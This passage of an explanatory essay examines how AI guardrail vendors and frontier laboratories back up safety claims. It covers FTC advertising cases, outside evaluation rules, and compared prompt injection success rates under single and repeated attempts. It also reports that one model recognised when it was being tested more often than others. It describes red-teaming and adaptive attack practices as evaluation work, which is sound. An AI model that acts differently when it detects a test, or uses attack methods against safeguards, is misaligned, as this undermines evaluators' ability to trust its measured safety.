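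Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, contradicted the first and third claims. The software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and it was not among the 100 best algorithms on one standard measure of accuracy. IntelliVision got its "millions of faces" from pictures of about 100,000 people, which it altered to make more. The guardrail vendor similarly turned 70 ideas into 700 attacks, but it advertised only the number of inputs, while IntelliVision advertised a number of faces.

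IntelliVision's anti-spoofing claim most resembles a perfect safety score. The company had tested the feature, but the FTC said the testing could not support an unqualified promise that the system "cannot be fooled". A vendor that wrote "cannot be jailbroken" based on 700 inputs would have the same problem, because no finite set of attacks can support that claim.

The word "bias" caused more difficulty because people disagree about what it means. In a second *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson declined to choose a definition. He argued that IntelliVision could have specified one and, because it didn't, had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. One such interpretation is equal error rates for all groups, which the software did not have. Buyers could also disagree about what "blocked" means. If the vendor counts as "blocked" a reply that apologises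 and then gives the recipe, it should say so in the advertisement.

IntelliVision also settled. The order bars it from making claims about accuracy or effectiveness without competent and reliable testing, according to *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies*, a post on the FTC's business blog (Ensor, 2024). The order became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

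### Workado's 98.3%

Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy, mostly to people who write marketing copy. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces the figure to a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it scored 98.3% on academic text.

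The 98.3% was a respectable measurement. The students had kept their training data out of the test, and they also published results for other kinds of writing. Workado ignored those results and ran no tests of its own. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written items.

The best-known number in the case, 53.2%, is often described wrongly. An FTC announcement called it the tool's accuracy in "independent testing". According to the complaint, it is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, and it comes from the model's own developers, who were independent of Workado but not of the model. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model was right about roughly 96% of the human ones. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss is therefore fair for AI-written text but too harsh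 for the tool as a whole, since a coin toss would mislabel about half of the human texts, though 74.5% is still far below 98.3%.

This case matters most for a vendor whose score is accurate. Workado's figure was a real result, but on the wrong kind of text, and the FTC treated the advertisement as deceptive because customers would expect the figure to hold for their own writing. A vendor whose guardrail blocks 700 English attacks is in much the same position if it sells the guardrail in Cardiff, where users may also write in Welsh.

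FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes an order requiring Workado to have, and keep, evidence of sufficient quantity, quality and timeliness for any claim about how well its detectors work. Workado must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Of all the duties in the three cases, this posting requirement would help the bakery most, because the owner could see what evidence supported a number before she paid for the product.

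### The FTC since then

The FTC brought the Evolv and IntelliVision cases under Lina Khan, President Biden's appointee, and finished the Workado case in August 2025 under Ferguson, whom President Trump made chairman. The basic rule has therefore survived a change of administration. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's guide, still tells advertisers they need substantiation before they make an objective claim.

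In December 2025 the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, and said the order had burdened innovation. But that case was about what customers might do with the product, not unsupported claims about how well it worked, so the cancellation gives the guardrail vendor little reassurance.

### Outside testing of the largest models

Advertising law requires evidence, but it doesn't require it to come from an outsider. Rules for the most powerful AI models have begun to require outside evidence.

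The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", such as by helping people make biological weapons. Developers who sign the code agree to have these models evaluated by qualified, independent outsiders as well as by their own staff. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access to the models after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards.

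The code has two main exemptions from the outside evaluation. A developer can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption is realistic because few organisations can do this work, but a developer could make it easier to use by setting demanding qualifications.

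California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they use outside evaluators and, for each new frontier model, the extent to which they used them. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* groups New York's law with California's as a transparency measure and reports that the Illinois legislature went further by passing SB 315, which requires independent audits.

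### Should evaluators need a license?

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have the government license outside evaluators. According to BillTrack50, its main duty would be for "very large frontier developers" to undergo continuing assessments by these licensed "independent verification organizations". LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry had already attacked an earlier draft for its "aggressive auditing regime".

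In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would also require outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

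Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that under the draft bill evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, complains that the bill would override many state laws without creating a federal system that could develop over time.

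Bullock's prediction is plausible. A fixed fee removes the evaluator's reason to skew one particular result, but the evaluator still has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be hired again, and the sponsored drug trials suggest that standard quality checks may miss the resulting bias. A license would set a minimum standard, and the threat of losing it would give evaluators a reason to be strict. But licensed firms would still compete for business, and a developer free to choose among them could pick the most lenient.

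Licensing also gives power to whoever grants the licenses, and a hostile official could misuse that control over evaluators. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft partly to protect itself from a government that had targeted it. The risk of misuse is a stronger reason for clear criteria and a right of appeal than for having no standards.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft included "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws, and its head of federal affairs suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. Hashim himself says the draft has good provisions on security and on models that escape their developer's control.

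### Where the law stops

The bakery's vendor is far too small for any of these rules on frontier models to cover it. Advertising law still applies, as it did to Workado, a small firm selling a $49 monthly subscription. Selling only to other businesses wouldn't exempt the vendor either. The law also applied to IntelliVision, which made its accuracy claim in presentations to trade customers, and to Evolv, whose buyers included school districts.

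But enforcement is slow. IntelliVision began making its claims in late 2018, and the FTC acted in December 2024. Workado's 98% claim appeared on its website until June 2024, more than a year before the order became final. A guardrail might go through dozens of versions in that time. The FTC also requests evidence from individual companies, usually in private, so most vendors can expect that nobody will ask for theirs.

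A careful vendor can also stay within the law by claiming less. It could advertise that its guardrail, at the strictest setting, blocked ten wordings of each of 70 attacks written by its own engineers, after repairs based on the same attacks. The claim would be true and supported by the log, but the bakery still wouldn't know how the guardrail handles a new attack. Advertising law requires the vendor's claim to match its evidence, but doesn't require the vendor to run a harder test, invite an adaptive attacker or publish the first run. Workado has to describe its evidence on its website because of its order, but a vendor without such an order can decide how much to disclose.

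## Evidence that makes a vendor's claim credible

The law doesn't require the bakery's vendor to disclose most of its testing, so a vendor that wants the owner's trust has to volunteer information she would otherwise never see. It can offer eleven kinds of evidence, each of which addresses a particular doubt about the score of 700 out of 700, though a dishonest vendor can fake all of them.

| Practice | Doubt it removes | Cost | How a vendor can fake it |
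|---|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | Which attackers the score covers | An hour of writing | Describe the attacker after the test, to match whatever the guardrail stopped |
| Unguarded baseline | Whether the attacks would have failed anyway | One more run | Simulate the baseline, or use an unusually weak model |
| Harmless requests | Whether the guardrail blocks everything | Collecting a few hundred real messages | Pick messages that look nothing like an attack, or loosen the settings for this run |
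| Results by number of attempts | Whether persistence pays | Computing time | Resend the same blocked message and count each try |
| Audited grader | Whether successes went unnoticed | Hours of reading | Audit only the obvious refusals |
| Pinned version | Whether the tested product is the one on sale | Little, unless the vendor must keep old versions running | Pin the guardrail but not the model behind it |
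| Held-out attacks by others | Blind spots and tuning | A fee or a favour | Rerun the "unseen" set until the score is good |
| Adaptive attack with its budget | Whether the guardrail survives someone who studies it | Days of skilled work | Hire a weak attacker and report the hours |
| Published failures | Whether this is the best of many runs | Embarrassment, and some help to attackers | Publish only trivial or repaired failures |
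| Tester's right to publish | Whether buyers would have heard about a bad result | Loss of control | Choose a lenient tester, or keep a veto over "confidential" findings |
| Retesting after changes | Whether the score is out of date | The whole bill again | Rerun only the old regression suite |

A buyer can catch many of these fakes by asking for one more detail. For example, "200 attempts" could mean 200 revised attacks or one message sent 200 times. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the attacker was a program trained to break earlier Claude models. In coding tasks with safeguards on, it succeeded on 2.09% of single attempts, and at least once within 200 attempts in 37.5% of scenarios.

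Test results can also depend on follow-up messages within a conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study from the security vendor Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that the ranking of AI models changed when the tests also included attacks spread over several messages.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a good example of reporting a perfect score alongside results that help readers interpret it. The model declined all 300 election-related requests that broke Anthropic's rules and refused only 0.17% of harmless ones. Anthropic also ran 120 longer conversations in which a simulated user pushed a little further with each message. The model responded appropriately 91% of the time in those. A reader who saw only the perfect score would have thought the model close to flawless on elections.

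A perfect score may also not carry over to a vendor's next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that three successive OpenAI models scored a perfect 1.000 on a set of difficult prompts about extremism, and that GPT-5.5 then scored 0.925. OpenAI says most of the declines in that set of tests were not statistically significant, so this one may be noise. But a customer relying on the older models' scores would have had no warning of it.

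### Why costly evidence persuades

Any vendor can publish a score of 700 out of 700, because even a weak guardrail can be repaired until it passes every test. A claim becomes credible when a vendor with a weak product would find it too risky or too expensive to make.

Economists call this *signalling*. Michael Spence described it in 1973 with the example of job applicants. An employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the course harder to finish. An expensive advertising campaign is a poor signal of quality because it costs a good vendor and a bad one the same.

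Suppose a vendor is deciding whether to let a skilled tester attack its guardrail for a week and publish whatever happens. A good report would bring in $50,000 of sales and a bad one would lose $100,000. If the guardrail is strong, the chance of a good report is 90%, and the vendor can expect to gain

0.9 × $50,000 − 0.1 × $100,000 = $35,000.

If the guardrail is weak and the chance is 10%, the same calculation gives a loss of $85,000. A vendor will therefore sign only if its guardrail is strong, so the bakery learns something from the vendor's response before the tester starts work.

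Either of two small changes ruins the signal. If the tester is lenient and gives weak products a good report 80% of the time, the weak vendor expects to make $20,000, so it signs too. If the vendor can withhold a bad report, it loses no money by getting one, so even with a strict tester the weak vendor expects to gain $5,000 before the tester's fee.

By this reasoning, the tester's right to publish and a serious adaptive attack are the most persuasive items in the table. A bad vendor can provide a threat model and a version number as easily as a good one, so these persuade nobody by themselves, but an outsider needs them to check the rest.

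Published failures are also persuasive because companies rarely invent bad news about themselves. Meta's April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* compares Meta's new model with three rivals on four sets of prompt injections. Muse Spark came last on three sets and next to last on the other. Meta also published Apollo Research's finding that the model recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined.

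I still don't think these admissions were very damaging. A company can gain a reputation for candour with little harm to itself by admitting to a problem its customers don't have yet. Meta described most of the agent results as a baseline for the future, because the attacks relied on connections to outside tools that its product didn't yet offer.

Anthropic also gave up favorable scores when it stopped reporting a Gray Swan benchmark on which its models had been at or near the maximum for several releases. It said the scores no longer distinguished one model from the next. The guardrail vendor could likewise keep its 700 inputs as a regression suite and remove them from its advertisement. Anthropic gave up little, though, because its models also led on the replacement benchmark.

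### Four laboratories' prompt injection figures

In the spring of 2026, the largest AI companies' prompt injection numbers didn't match, which made them hard for a buyer to compare. VentureBeat compared four companies after Anthropic published its Opus 4.8 card on May 28. In the table below, the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta figures come from the companies' own documents, and the Google row follows VentureBeat's account of the Gemini 3 model card.

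| Company and model | Where the attacks arrived | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% succeed; 2.09% with safeguards | 57.5% of scenarios within 200; 37.5% with safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Operating a computer | 7.14%; 5.11% with safeguards | 50.0% within 200; 57.1% with safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5%; 0.5% with safeguards | 62.8% within 10; 3.9% with safeguards |
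| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Links to outside services | Robustness score of 0.963 | Not given |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Not given | "Increased resistance" | Not given |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Simulated office tasks | 11.7% | 33.2% within 5 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Web search, harder set | 77.3% | 90.0% within 5 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Gray Swan's private benchmark | 6.7% | 66.6% within 100 |

VentureBeat's grid wrongly listed Meta as having published no report on a closed model and gave a figure for Meta's separate guardrail software instead. Meta's Muse Spark report had already been out for a month, and its figures were among the worst that any of the four companies had published about itself.

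Anthropic says it tested Opus 4.8 with browser attacks that professional red-teamers had developed against the older Opus 4.7, although VentureBeat also described the attackers as adapting in real time. Anthropic warns that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model, so an attacker who studied Opus 4.8 might do better than 31.5%.

VentureBeat was right that nobody can rank the companies from these figures. If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that failed, then 3.7% succeeded. But those were attacks OpenAI already knew about, and the card omits how many there were and how often OpenAI tried each one. The previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.998, which Mowshowitz thought was far too high for a realistic test (*GPT 5.5*).

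Meta's report supports him. When Meta and Gray Swan tested GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time in the office tasks and 30.7% in the harder web searches. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time within 100 attempts. OpenAI's score implies a rate of 0.2%. The settings may have differed as well as the attacks, but a buyer could have taken any of these numbers as GPT-5.4's overall failure rate.

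Google gives buyers even less information. VentureBeat reports that the Gemini 3 card describes improvements over earlier models without absolute attack success rates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* likewise presents other safety results as changes from the previous model. It lists a change of −3.1% on one test of harmful text, which is hard to interpret without the previous model's score.

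Ranking companies by each one's worst figure for a single attempt is misleading. It puts Google first with nothing against it, then OpenAI at 3.7%, Anthropic at 31.5% and Meta at 77.3%. The order changed when Meta ran the same attacks on a model from each company in its harder web searches. The attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 30.7% against GPT-5.4, 63.3% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 77.3% against Muse Spark. The set had only 30 tasks, and two of the models were older than those in the table. Still, Anthropic's model did best by a wide margin in a competitor's test, even though Anthropic had published one of the worst figures about its own product.

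Full figures also let readers disagree with the company's description of them. Anthropic calls Opus 4.8's coding result with safeguards a "slight regression" from Opus 4.7, but the rate per attempt rose nearly fivefold, from 0.43% to 2.09%. Anthropic defends this as a better balance with false alarms, which may be true.

With the safeguards, the attack success rate for computer use over 200 attempts also rises from 50.0% to 57.1%, but the whole rise comes from a single successful attempt in one of the test's 14 scenarios. Anthropic explains this in a footnote, so readers don't have to guess the cause.

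A buyer also has to check which configuration she is getting. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% browser figure applies to Anthropic's own products, which have safeguards that a business building directly on the model doesn't get. If the bakery's developer built its assistant directly on the model, 31.5% would be the better starting point.

Meta tested again in July, when it released Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 0.7% for one attempt in the office tasks, against 11.9% for the old model, and 0.3% on Gray Swan's benchmark, against 6.1%. Meta had said in April that these results would guide its training, so some of the gain may come from training aimed at these particular tests. But Gray Swan keeps its attacks private, and the improvement there was proportionally about as large. Publishing the bad April figures also made the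 July ones easier to believe, because readers could see that a Meta model could do badly on the same tests.

### Reporting standards and levels of assurance

The companies' figures would be easier to compare if everyone reported the same details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It builds on an earlier checklist, revised with outside reviewers. A reader gives a company's report one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and zero for the rest.

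STREAM doesn't cover guardrails or prompt injection, but its scoring would suit the eleven practices in the table. A vendor that reported only "700/700 blocked" would score zero out of eleven. A total can mislead, though, because a vendor could collect the easy points and skip the adaptive attack. Reporting scores also measure only how clearly a company describes its test, so a bad test described in full would score well.

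It is unclear how widely companies have adopted STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' spring 2025 reports with STREAM, partly to find out which recommendations developers would struggle to follow. The companies wrote those reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison provides a baseline for measuring later adoption. For prompt injection, VentureBeat found no industry standard for measurement.

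A standard for reports doesn't determine how thoroughly anyone checks them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes adding a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the leading AI companies. Accountants already use such levels. For *limited assurance*, the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for oddities, then reports that nothing seemed wrong. For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant tests the records and states outright that the accounts are fair.

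A similar scale would help buyers of AI products, because "independently tested" is now used for everything from a two-day rerun of the vendor's own tests to months of work inside a company. The proposal also calls for secure access to companies' private information and for assurance that continues as risks change. It examines alternatives to having the audited company pay. The proposal is aimed at leading AI companies, so it would not cover the bakery's vendor.

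### Where a block rate fits in a safety case

A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting, with evidence for each step. British regulators require one from nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The author must state the exact claim and the assumptions it depends on, and a reviewer looks for a step that fails.

For the bakery, a modest claim might be that no message from a stranger can make the assistant spend more than $1,000 in a day. The argument could run as follows:

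1. The assistant can spend money only through the flour-ordering system. The evidence is its list of permissions.
2. That system rejects any order that would take the day's total above 50 sacks. The evidence is the code, and tests at the limit that include several small orders in a row.
3. A sack costs at most $20. The evidence is the supplier's contract.
4. The most the assistant can spend in a day is therefore 50 × $20, or $1,000.

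The claim would hold even if the guardrail blocked nothing. The block rate matters if the owner also wants to claim that such days will be rare. If she expects 20 hostile emails a year and the guardrail misses 9% of them, she can expect about two bad days a year, costing at most about $1,800 in total. That estimate holds only for senders who resemble the attackers in the test. A determined attacker might cause a bad day every week until someone noticed.

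The recipe is a harder case because no daily limit can contain the damage once a rival has it. Unless the owner moves the file out of the assistant's reach, the whole argument depends on the block rate.

Writing down a claim's assumptions makes it easier to notice when one stops being true. In April, Meta argued that most of the agent attacks it had tested were not a present risk, since attackers couldn't yet use Muse Spark with outside tools. In July, it opened version 1.1 to developers who could connect such tools. Meta acknowledged that attackers could now use the model this way, and based its new assessment on that riskier use.

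A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. A vendor that believes in its guardrail could easily write the same kind of document, so there is good reason for a sceptic to review the vendor's safety case before a customer sees it.

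### What a one-person project can afford

Small vendors may object that only rich companies can afford to produce this evidence. Hiring skilled attackers for days costs more than some guardrail projects earn in a year. Disclosing weak results is also risky when competitors don't disclose theirs. TealTiger's developer published a detection rate of 37%, and a buyer comparing that with a rival's "100% blocked" may not ask who wrote the rival's test.

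The second complaint is more serious. In theory, buyers can fix the problem by assuming the worst about any vendor that publishes nothing, provided that they can compare the figures that vendors do publish. The best vendor then gains by disclosing, the next best has to follow to avoid being taken for the worst, and so on. VentureBeat gives roughly this advice, telling buyers to treat a missing figure as a sign that the product is untested. But the four laboratories' figures show that the market is far from having comparable figures, so for now an honest vendor will probably lose some sales to a boastful one.

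A vendor can limit the damage from a bad number by publishing the comparison with it. "Nine of 100 attacks got through" sounds poor on its own, but much better next to the 62 that got through without the guardrail.

The complaint about cost is weaker, because most of the practices need time more than money. One person working alone could do the following in about three days:

- Write a paragraph on who the attackers are and what they want, and freeze a numbered version of the guardrail.
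- Run the tests with the guardrail on, with it off, and with a crude list of forbidden words in its place.
- Run 300 harmless messages from real use, at the setting customers will get.
- Read every reply instead of trusting a script. At 20 seconds each, 700 replies take about four hours.
- Ask someone else for new attacks, or take a collection published after the freeze. Run it once and publish the result, whatever it is.
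- Give a friend the code and an evening to break the guardrail, and record the hours and what happened.
- Publish the log of every run, including the first, and repeat the tests on new attacks after any major change.

If a friend spends an evening trying to get past the developer's safeguards and fails, that is weak evidence that the safeguards work, but a successful attempt teaches the developer a great deal at little expense.

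When a developer releases the code openly, anyone can test the guardrail and publish the result without asking permission. This is one of the most persuasive practices in the table, and it takes the developer almost no extra work. As with a bounty, the developer should say how many people have tried.

### The claim, rewritten

The invented vendor can start by reading its 700 replies. It will find the 14 in which the assistant apologised and then gave the recipe anyway, so the perfect score is gone. What remains supports a statement like this one:

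> In our own test, our guardrail and the model behind it stopped 686 of 700 attacks, at the guardrail's strictest setting and with one try per attack. Our engineers wrote all the attacks in English, using ten wordings for each of 70 ideas. An earlier version let at least 45 through, and we used those same attacks to repair it. We have not tested attacks written by anyone else, so we don't know how well the guardrail stops new ones. We also have not measured false alarms.

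No marketing department would print that, which is a fair measure of how little the original test established. Suppose the vendor then spends three days on the list above, with the results used as examples earlier. It now has something shorter to say, and more useful to a bakery:

> At the setting we ship, our guardrail cut successful attacks from 62 to 9 out of 100. An outsider wrote the attacks after we had finished this version. The guardrail also blocked 2 of 300 harmless messages. A tester who had read our code extracted the secret recipe in three hours, so we advise against giving the assistant any secret you can't risk leaking. The full log is on our website.
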